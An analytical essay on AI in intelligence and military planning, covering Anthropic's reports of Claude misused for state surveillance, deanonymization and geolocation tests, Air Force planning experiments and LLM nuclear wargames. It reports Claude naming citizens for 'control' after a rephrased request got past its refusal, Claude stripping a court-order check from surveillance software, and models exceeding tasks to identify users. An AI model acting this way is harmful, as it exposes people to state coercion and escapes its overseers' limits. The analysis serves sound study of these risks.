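Models may also lean towards the answer the user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen frontier models on analysis for management research and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often also the most likely to change them when pushed towards a particular answer. Military questions often carry similar pressure, since a staff that has already planned an operation would like to hear that it will work. An analyst can easily test for this by giving the model the same documents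 twice, with the question slanted in opposite directions, and comparing the answers.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No human took part in writing the report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and language translation among the projects' subjects.

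Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, and promised that they would not do analysts' thinking for them. That promise is hard to reconcile with drafting key judgments, which are a report's main conclusions. An analyst who starts from a finished draft has to notice what is missing from it, a skill analysts learn by working through raw material. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends that the service plan for the loss of these skills, for instance by developing datasets for analysts to train on.

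### Three users of Claude

Anthropic found that a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups was misusing its service. Such a unit has less reason to care about errors. According to the company, the unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

In the matching case, GTG-14020, one operator probably ran such a desk, with four streams of work. The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages and filled in Chinese-language dossiers from fixed templates. The templates covered the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage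 over a person. The operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint".

The claim about the teams presumably rests on something a user wrote, since Anthropic can see what its users type but can't count the staff of a Chinese office. If the claimed output of "thousands" means 2,000 a month, the office finishes about 90 investigations each working day, and a single reviewer would have about five minutes to check each one. A template with a space for scandals also makes the model more likely to report one. An army that acts on a false report may lose soldiers, whereas a false dossier mostly harms the person it describes, so this kind of office can accept an error rate that would make the same tool useless to a careful military staff.

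Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He also said that some users had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. Switching is easy for translation and summary, so banning a surveillance office's account probably does little more than inconvenience it.

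In GTG-17003, a user in China who claimed to edit an internal defence publication with a team of three had Claude collect public information on directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other beams of energy. These included a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon against drone swarms that had become public only days earlier. The user tried to identify the device that generated its microwaves, and the device's supplier, by having Claude assign probabilities to the candidates and repeatedly revise them. Claude also traced who owned the suppliers, ranked sources by credibility, and drafted public records requests to a foreign military's programme office. The results included a 23-page report for senior leaders and other briefings with appendices of about 45 pages.

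All of this material was public, and a larger team could have read it without Claude. Claude mostly added speed and scale, with some depth in the technical guesswork. The user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon and develop countermeasures. How much the briefings helped depends on whether Claude identified the right device, which Anthropic does not report. Confident probability estimates that pointed to the wrong supplier could have set the effort back.

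In GTG-14010, Claude supplied a language skill that the user lacked. The user worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic, and wanted to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The user extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with other software. Claude turned the messages into Chinese-language records and profiled people who might be easier to recruit because of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. It also helped match accounts and locate people.

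Over several days, Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were to be handed to a case officer. Because the user could not judge the Arabic, Claude also played an Arabic-speaking expert who reviewed the messages for dialect, military terms and psychology. This was a weak check, since a model reviewing its own work is likely to miss mistakes it made.

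Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted the offer of payment. The possible harm is still severe, because the user singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, and the Chinese police can reach those relatives. Claude refused several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and the mass creation of fake personas. But it translated the conversations, which the user could not have held without a translator.

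## Identifying and locating people from scattered data

Before the Chinese-speaking operator could write to anyone in Syria, somebody had to work out whom to contact and where those people were. Intelligence services call this targeting. A targeter finds people of interest, learns why they matter, and locates them. Most of the work is reading and comparing information.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) starts from the claim that the cost of analysts protects most people from this attention more than secrecy does. Suppose a woman posts about protests under a nickname. On another platform, under a different nickname, she complains about night shifts at a children's hospital, and a photo of her dog shows a tram stop. A local running club lists her real name beside a finishing time she once boasted about. None of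 this is secret, and a good analyst could connect it in a day or two. But no agency will spend two days on everyone who attends a demonstration, so she is safe until somebody singles her out.

If a model can join the data for a few dollars, this protection weakens in two ways, both of which Anthropic expects. Small groups that never had analysts can do this work, and large services can work through data they already hold but have no time to read.

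The best evidence on the cost comes from Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. One of them works at Anthropic, but ETH Zurich directed the research and ran the main experiments. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to strip out names, links and handles, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts and asked who it was. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

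People who publish their LinkedIn page have little to hide, so the agent would do worse against someone careful. The comparison with older software is more informative. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, requiring 99 percent of the proposed matches to be correct. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent of the true matches, while a series of language models found 45.1 percent. Before language models, matching at this scale required either software that hardly worked or thousands of hours of skilled labour. Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, which fits the claim that the uplift comes from lower cost.

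### Linking accounts

Anthropic tested account linking on invented people. A model generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, across WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, with sparser evidence linking the accounts in the harder tasks. In each task, the model under test had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into targets, useful associates of targets, and bystanders.

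Anthropic scored both jobs by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that does well on only one of the two gets a low score. A model with 90 percent recall and 10 percent precision, like the message sorter in the earlier example, gets an F1 of 0.18.

Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was best both at linking accounts and at sorting people into categories. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind them on the hard ones, where the invented people took more care to hide. It sorted people about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 came last at sorting.

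The typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read them, and much longer to analyse them systematically. Mythos Preview delivered a complete assessment in about 11 minutes, roughly 14 times faster than the reading alone. No analyst did the tasks, so the comparison leaves out how accurate a person would have been and how long someone would need to check the model's answer. The larger gain is in scale, because one analyst can run a hundred such tasks at once.

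Anthropic also concedes that the posts were artificial and repetitively phrased, and it treats the scores as a way to rank models. Invented people may be easier to link than real ones, since one program wrote all their accounts.

### Locating a photograph

For the photo test, Anthropic took 6,000 images from a public collection of Flickr photographs with known coordinates, sampling by continent and removing those that nobody could locate, such as close-ups. The models saw only the image and had no search tools. Results were similar on another set of photos taken after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not just remembering the pictures.

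| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The strongest models' lead seems to come from better vision and broader knowledge of the world. Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 associated the name with a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 guessed Wellington, and Opus 5 guessed Melbourne.

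Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players look around a Street View scene and guess where it is. In 458 matches, the top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km, the next division 174 km, and the mid-level Gold Division 1,714 km. Anthropic concluded that its best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos.

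That comparison is weaker than it looks. The players' results come from *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), which tested its own program against human players in matches where the game made the rounds harder as play went on. The 151 km therefore reflects harder scenes than an average sample would contain. But the players could turn and move around the scene, whereas Anthropic's models got a single still picture.

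*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world championship finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of about 207 km, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged about 70 km. Moving around the scene had mostly wasted the model's limited steps, and when the researchers prevented it, the model's score improved to the equivalent of about 110 km. The conditions were unequal here too, since the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. On current evidence, the best players may still beat general-purpose models at this game.

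Other software is a more useful comparison than GeoGuessr champions, because few intelligence services employ such players. PIGEON, the program that Haas and colleagues built, beat the top division of players in 2023. They noted that the US Defense Department and the US Army had paid for some of the earlier research in the field. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer specialist model, trained on 44 million photos with a single graphics processor. On 4,000 pictures from the same Flickr collection that Anthropic used, it placed 41.9 percent within 1 km of where they were taken and 59.7 percent within 25 km. Anthropic's best model placed 23.7 percent within 1 km.

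The two samples differ, and Anthropic's was probably harder, because Flickr users photograph the same famous places and Anthropic spread its sample across continents. On another set of Flickr pictures, the specialist model placed 21.9 percent within 1 km, about the same as the Mythos models. So for a service with one photo and a few engineers, a frontier language model adds little or nothing to the accuracy of the guess. A language model needs no engineers, and it adds more when the photo comes with a caption, a username and a month of posts, because it can use all of them together while the specialist program uses only the picture. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could infer a user's location from ordinary snapshots well enough to make an attacker's work much easier.

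### Locating a writer

In the third test, the models had to work out where people lived from their posts. The posts came from GeoText, a set of American tweets from 2010 with coordinates. Anthropic defined each user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they sent most of their messages, and dropped users in the test portion without a clear home, leaving 1,697. The models read one week of each user's posts, with names and handles replaced by codes, and could use a restricted search tool.

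The data had been public for 16 years, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised it. It gave them the codes of 185 users but none of their posts, and no model did better than always guessing New York City. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a code or copied a stretch of a user's text.

Given the posts, Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20.1 km. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were less than 2 km behind, and Sonnet 5 had a median error of 31.3 km. Two Chinese open-weight models did nearly as well, Kimi K3 with 26.4 km and GLM 5.2 with 31.0 km. Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km.

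An error of 20 km is small enough to identify a metropolitan area, but a circle of that radius is larger than New York City. Only 135 users, or 8 percent, had at least one model reliably place them within 1 km. Of these, 95 had more or less revealed their location by naming a dormitory, street or local venue. Another 17 revealed it through dialect, slang, bus and train lines or sports teams. Anthropic attributed the other 23 mostly to lucky guesses, in which the model named a city centre and the user happened to live nearby.

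*Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2018) lists earlier results on the same tweets, which give an idea of how much the language models added. With text alone, the best earlier method had a median error of 389 km. Most methods that also used records of who mentioned whom got between 32 and 61 km, because people mostly talk to others nearby. These programs learned from thousands of users whose locations the researchers already knew, while the language models needed no such training. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had removed users without a clear home. Even so, language models located people much more accurately from text alone, which helps anyone who has only a person's posts. A state that held the network data could already do nearly as well as the language models in 2018.

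The models also went further than Anthropic asked, regularly trying to identify users in order to find out where they lived. One user had included a grandmother's surname in a memorial post, and both Mythos models searched surname or genealogy records for it. They found the family's area, but their estimates were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Anthropic suspects that models with unrestricted search and several rounds of work would do better, and has been cautious about testing this.

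### What the tests leave open

None of the three tests measured uplift directly, which would take a controlled trial with analysts. This is their most important limit, and Anthropic states it itself. The photo test comes closest, because other researchers have published results for specialist software on similar pictures, and the uplift over that software is small. For account linking, the comparison by Lermen and colleagues suggests a large uplift, but their programs linked real people on other platforms.

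The tests also don't cover battlefield conditions. They concern people in large cities with fixed homes, and Anthropic says it has yet to test whether a model can locate a moving person in open country in near real time. A month-old home address, though enough for the police, is of little use for aiming artillery.

Anthropic has a stake in how readers interpret these results. The same study, which also tested models on drone software, argues for safety classifiers, more caution about open-weight models and keeping advanced chips out of China. The last two would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But the results don't show a large lead for Anthropic, since its best model and a free Chinese one were only about 6 km apart on the text test. If Anthropic blocked everyone who wanted to locate people from their posts, those users would lose little by switching to the Chinese model.

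### Services that already hold the data

In some of the state surveillance operations that Anthropic found between January and July 2026, Claude analysed people, and in others it wrote software that collects or analyses data about them.

In June, Anthropic banned an account that it ties to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean. The customer gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts from users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Claude returned each writer's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. The project was still a pilot. In China, someone with links to a municipal cyber police unit and a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close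 monitoring or a coercive summons.

Analysis of this kind often starts from an existing list. An Iranian operator used Claude to run a program that gathered public information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora whom the operator had already chosen. Another, labelled GTG-30005, had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The handbooks contained names of American personnel from the captions of public military photos, the codes that ships and aircraft broadcast to identify themselves, and a list of websites that reveal the navy's movements. All of this information was public, so the labour-cost claim fits this case well. A small staff could have collected it by hand, but keeping it up to date would have been tedious.

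The larger Iranian case, GTG-34007, involved both uses. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary domestic security agencies. One unit, with seven departments and offices across the provinces, claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse the connections in 155,216 tweets, and the resulting analysis listed 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a shared case-management system. A file in Arman has a tab marked "action" and holds a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

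The second unit, in Qom, used Claude mainly as a programmer. With Claude's help, it built a tool to match phone numbers to names, another to unmask users of a messaging app, and a fake page to collect national identity numbers. The unit's main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for prayer times and harvested users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling, but a request to match a phone number with a name looks much like ordinary programming, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software.

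In Mali, a single customer, probably an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, used Claude almost entirely to write software. The result, Lakana 360, is a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Its features include recognising a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption, inferring secret meetings, and checking individuals against the national biometric register. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

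Claude did not write those dossiers. The platform runs local models on the service's own computers, and Axios reports that the government deployed it after Anthropic had banned the account. A ban can interrupt analysis because the customer needs the model again for each new batch of posts. Finished software keeps working without the model, and the model's developer cannot see what it does, so the developer has to recognise the project while the customer is still building it.

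Scattered public data played little part in Mali. The phone companies' records were never public, and the state could obtain them because it has power over the companies. Claude did the work of engineers who would have been expensive and hard to find. The labour-cost argument therefore applies to building surveillance systems as well as to reading what they collect. The Malian case may be the more harmful one, because one consultant's work exposed everyone with a phone. But nobody has shown that the government could not have bought a similar system from a commercial vendor.

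### Looking for a hundred people among a million

Cheap analysis tempts a service to screen everyone, and errors then multiply. Take a hypothetical service that screens one million people for 100 targets. Its model detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else:

true matches = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false matches = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The model correctly classifies 99 percent of the people it screens, but only about one in 112 of the people it flags is a target. Better detection would hardly help, because a model that found all 100 targets would still flag 9,999 other people. Only a lower false alarm rate would make the list much more useful.

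The service still gains a great deal. If analysts needed 2.5 hours to read each person's posts, as in Anthropic's test, screening a million people would take about 1,400 analysts a full year. Checking only the 10,089 people on the list would take 14. At the one to four dollars per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, screening the million people with a model would cost one to four million dollars. People used to be protected because no service could spare 1,400 analysts to find a hundred targets. That protection is gone, but the service still needs 14 analysts to check the list.

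A service could try to replace them with a second automatic check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 81 targets and about 100 other people would remain, so targets would make up nearly half the list. But a second model that reads the same posts will often make the same mistake, such as taking a journalist who writes about a banned group for a member of it. A check against other evidence, such as phone records, would help more, which is one reason states that hold such records gain more from these tools than outsiders do.

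The other remedy is to flag only near-certain cases. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, the same proportion as 100 targets in a million, their method would still find about 9 percent of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported would be correct. In the example, the service would get a list of about nine targets and one innocent person, which is far more usable than the list of 10,089.

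However, the estimate depends on a very small number of false alarms. The test included only 5,000 users who had no match, and a single false alarm among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4 percent, so the method must have flagged none of them at that setting. Zero false alarms in 5,000 is still compatible with a true rate as high as 0.06 percent, or 600 false alarms in a million people. A service that relied on the estimate could not tell in advance whether it would get a list of ten names or several hundred.

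An error rate of 1 percent across Mali's 25 million SIM cards would affect 250,000 of them. Anthropic gives no error rate for Lakana 360, and perhaps nobody has measured one. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, which would have forced an officer to justify each search. At the consultant's request, Claude removed that requirement from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers.

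## Drafting and comparing plans

Once a military has found a gun battery or a person, its staff plans what to do next, and a language model could be used at almost every stage of that planning.

### From an order to a decision

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes four stages of planning: analyzing the mission, developing courses of action (proposed ways of carrying out the mission), analyzing those courses of action, and making the decision.

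Suppose a division gets an order to capture a bridge intact by Friday. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order demands, which forces are available and what the enemy will probably do. It then develops two or three courses of action, such as a direct attack behind artillery fire, or a crossing upstream by one brigade while another feints at the bridge. To analyse them, the staff plays each one out on a map, turn by turn. One officer announces a move, another answers for the enemy, the first responds, and the rest track losses, fuel and time. The staff then scores the options, and an officer briefs the commander, who picks one, combines two or sends the staff back to work.

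A language model can extract the tasks from a long order, draft options, play the enemy, keep the record and write the briefing. Early mistakes do the most damage. If the order is to capture a bridge intact and the model's summary leaves out "intact", every option may begin by shelling the bridge.

The model's influence is hardest to see in the scoring. If the direct attack gets 8 out of 10 for speed and 5 for how long the division could keep it up, while the upstream crossing gets 6 and 8, the crossing wins 14 to 13 with equal weights. If speed counts double, the attack wins 21 to 20. A model that sets the scores and weights has come close to choosing the plan, even though the commander makes the decision.

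### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Henley (2026) reported the latest in September. The two experiments with published results on planning options date from 2025.

In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that July, six companies and an Air Force software team had two weeks to write tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), in an hour two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

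That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take an officer 50 minutes to review at ten seconds each. The tools therefore ranked their solutions and often gave reasons for the ranking, as DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports. An officer in a hurry will look at only the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of solutions.

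Accounts of the speed gain differ widely. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put it at sixteenfold. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that the tools generated 10 options in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to generate three. From those numbers, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools were 400 times faster per option. Ohlund's figure may include the time people needed to use the tools' answers, which would make it the more useful of the two.

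Ohlund said that the software's error rate was about the same as people's, which is compatible with Claude's statement that some of the plans would not have worked. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that relies on an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. An experienced officer would notice this problem, but might miss it after reviewing dozens of plans in a morning.

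In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the tools produced options in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable.

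The Air Force gave no sample size, but the percentages imply a minimum. If each is a simple share of options, rounded to the nearest percent, the best tool must have produced at least 29 options and the crews at least 21. Even with samples that small, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 83 to 99 percent for the tool and 28 to 68 percent for the crews. These don't overlap, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap.

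The Air Force's choice of figures is a bigger concern. The 97 percent is the rate for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent appears to describe the crews in general. Picking the best tool after the test overstates how well the tools perform. If seven equally good tools each had a true success rate of 80 percent and each produced 30 options, the highest score among them would average about 90 percent. A fair comparison would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

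The official account also does not name the people who judged viability. Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that, in a 2024 forerunner, members of the team that ran the programme assessed the tools. If the same people judged DASH-3, they had an interest in the result, and they may have known which options came from a machine. Officers from outside the programme, scoring unlabelled options, would have given a more reliable result.

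The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund conceded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put crews under stress and gave them problems outside their training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company with the 97 percent score had already reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its tool. The one-minute figure does not include that work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

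War also confronts tired people with unfamiliar problems, so the comparison has some value. DASH-3 is decent evidence that software with clean data can draft workable options faster than a stressed crew, but weak evidence about how much better those options are. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equal time, doing one instantly would save about 8 percent of the total time.

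It is also unclear how much of this was done by language models. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, and its call for the 2026 events, posted on FedOps (2026), mentions "many different AI/automation approaches". One company, Raft, announced that it had demonstrated a system containing large language models at a DASH event, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. After DASH-3, Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations but remained wary of them, particularly with language models. That suggests at least some of the tools used language models.

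However, optimisation software is well suited to matching weapons to targets. Officials described the errors as factors missing from an algorithm, and one would expect a search program to produce 6,000 solutions an hour. A language model could have turned the briefing documents into data, or explained the rankings, while other software did the matching. The DASH results therefore support planning software in general but can't be credited to language models.

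### What faster planning would change in an air campaign

Such tools might shorten the 72-hour air planning cycle, because its 30-hour matching step resembles the DASH-2 task. If software cut that step to three hours, the cycle would still take at least 45 hours, and longer if the staff already overlaps that step with others. Automatic order-writing would save far less time.

A shorter planning cycle would not by itself produce more missions. Each day of flying needs its own plan, and each plan takes three days, so the staff always has about three under way. The number of missions depends on aircraft, crews and munitions, and munitions can run short for the reasons discussed earlier for ammunition resupply. A shorter cycle would mainly give the commander more up-to-date plans, or let fewer planners produce the same plans.

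Suppose an air defence battery moves every three days, and the staff plans a strike on its location at the start of the planning cycle. The battery will always have moved by the end of a 72-hour cycle, but it would still be there about three times in eight after a 45-hour one. Air forces would not gain all of this from the shorter cycle, because the kill chain already catches some moving targets. But a commander could also change the aim of a whole day's flying a day later than is possible now, which quick reaction to single targets cannot replace.

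### Planning teams with a chatbot

Trials at US staff colleges come closer to measuring what language models add, because officers used the models directly. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu report in *Human-Machine Planning* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that the students used it most during mission analysis and less as planning went on.

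Their explanation is that a model helps most with "divergent" thinking, when a team collects ideas before sorting them. They found its value clearest at this stage, before the team turns those ideas into courses of action. The evidence, which comes from surveys and usage counts, has other possible explanations. Many students had little practice with the tool and became frustrated. Those who kept using it later reported better answers, but people who got poor answers had presumably stopped.

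Chapa and Cantu also found that students used the model more when the exercise gave them a job outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when planning supplies or information operations. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own field and often found that the answers repeated what they knew. They also tended to ask each other before they asked the model. A small headquarters with no logistician may therefore gain a lot from a model, while a full staff would gain less. The model in these trials is now out of date, and a current one would probably be more useful to specialists.

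The most favourable result comes from the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers each used a language model to play out a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that these groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without the model completed one or two. Instructors and students who took part in the exercise wrote the article.

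For each turn, the officers entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. The model wrote an account of 800 to 1,200 words covering losses, fuel, new intelligence and questions for the commander. The officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check it. The model was poor at judging positions on a map, so the team gave it a lettered and numbered grid.

Nine turns appears to be the combined total of the two groups. If so, each completed four or five, a gain of two to five times. In the sixth turn the model also identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. But the officers had to correct it repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality because the model underestimated how many missiles a strong opponent would fire at once, and they had to stop it from moving supply units without orders. Earlier versions of the system had favoured the American side.

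These corrections worry me less as errors than as a sign of where errors would go unnoticed.

A plan tested against an enemy who fires too few missiles will look better than it is. Ninety seconds is enough time to catch the error only if someone present already knows the right number.

The article also counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the model used hundreds of random trials within each turn. Random trials show how much luck could change the outcome of one plan, but they do not examine 900 different plans. A language model that doesn't run a program to calculate the spread of outcomes can still write a convincing one.

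An exercise at the Army War College in July 2025 went worse. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), who watched it, report in *AI Command and Staff* that a team asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this after 30 minutes, and one of them still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

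In another War College exercise, on a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission by a 2024 model can't support so broad a claim, especially since the students made the same one. The anchoring is better evidence because it concerns the people, and a newer model could make it worse by being right more often. Staff can guard against it by writing their own outline before they see the model's, which Chapa and Cantu's advice to compare the two also requires.

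Trials are becoming more common. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held in November 2025, and an article in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) reports on testing commercial Claude on Army processes. None of the American college trials randomly assigned officers to work with or without a model, so their results could reflect keener students or better preparation rather than the model's effect.

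### COA-GPT and its successors

Researchers have also tried to automate the drafting itself. The early landmark was COA-GPT, which Goecks and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes the commander's mission as text or an image, returns courses of action within seconds, and can then refine them. COA-GPT relies on in-context learning, which means it puts military doctrine and expert knowledge into the model's prompt instead of retraining the model, so users can easily change the doctrine by editing the prompt.

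A plan written in seconds may not work, so later systems also test it. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language model agents break the commander's intent into smaller and smaller actions. A second module then simulates an opponent acting against the plan and measures the result. Compared with a single request to a language model, the system improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the average cost of operations by 41.7 percent.

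Those figures show the value of splitting up the work and checking it, but not an advantage over a human staff, which was not the baseline. The gains also hold only inside the simulation, and a system that improves plans by testing them in a simulator will exploit the simulator's errors.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that calculation cannot capture morale, the enemy's reactions or false information. Gallitelli cites the American practice of measuring progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure effective. The objection is strong against any system that picks the plan with the highest score, but weaker against one that drafts options for officers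 to criticise, since a human staff also works from incomplete numbers.

Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, write that secrecy makes it difficult to assess how far armies have developed such systems.

### Escalation in wargames

Other researchers have asked models to play national leaders in a crisis, to see whether they would advise restraint. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One model at a time played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each action carried a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without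 the usual training on human feedback.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the Rivera study with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result shows that the earlier findings were partly due to default settings. But the score measures only escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand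 would get a very good score. A user who wanted aggressive advice could also presumably change the prompt to encourage escalation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes the most elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

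Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of 14 cases (86 percent), Gemini in 11 (79 percent) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64 percent), counting each side separately when a model played itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice pushed GPT-5.2 up to it from a lower level. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

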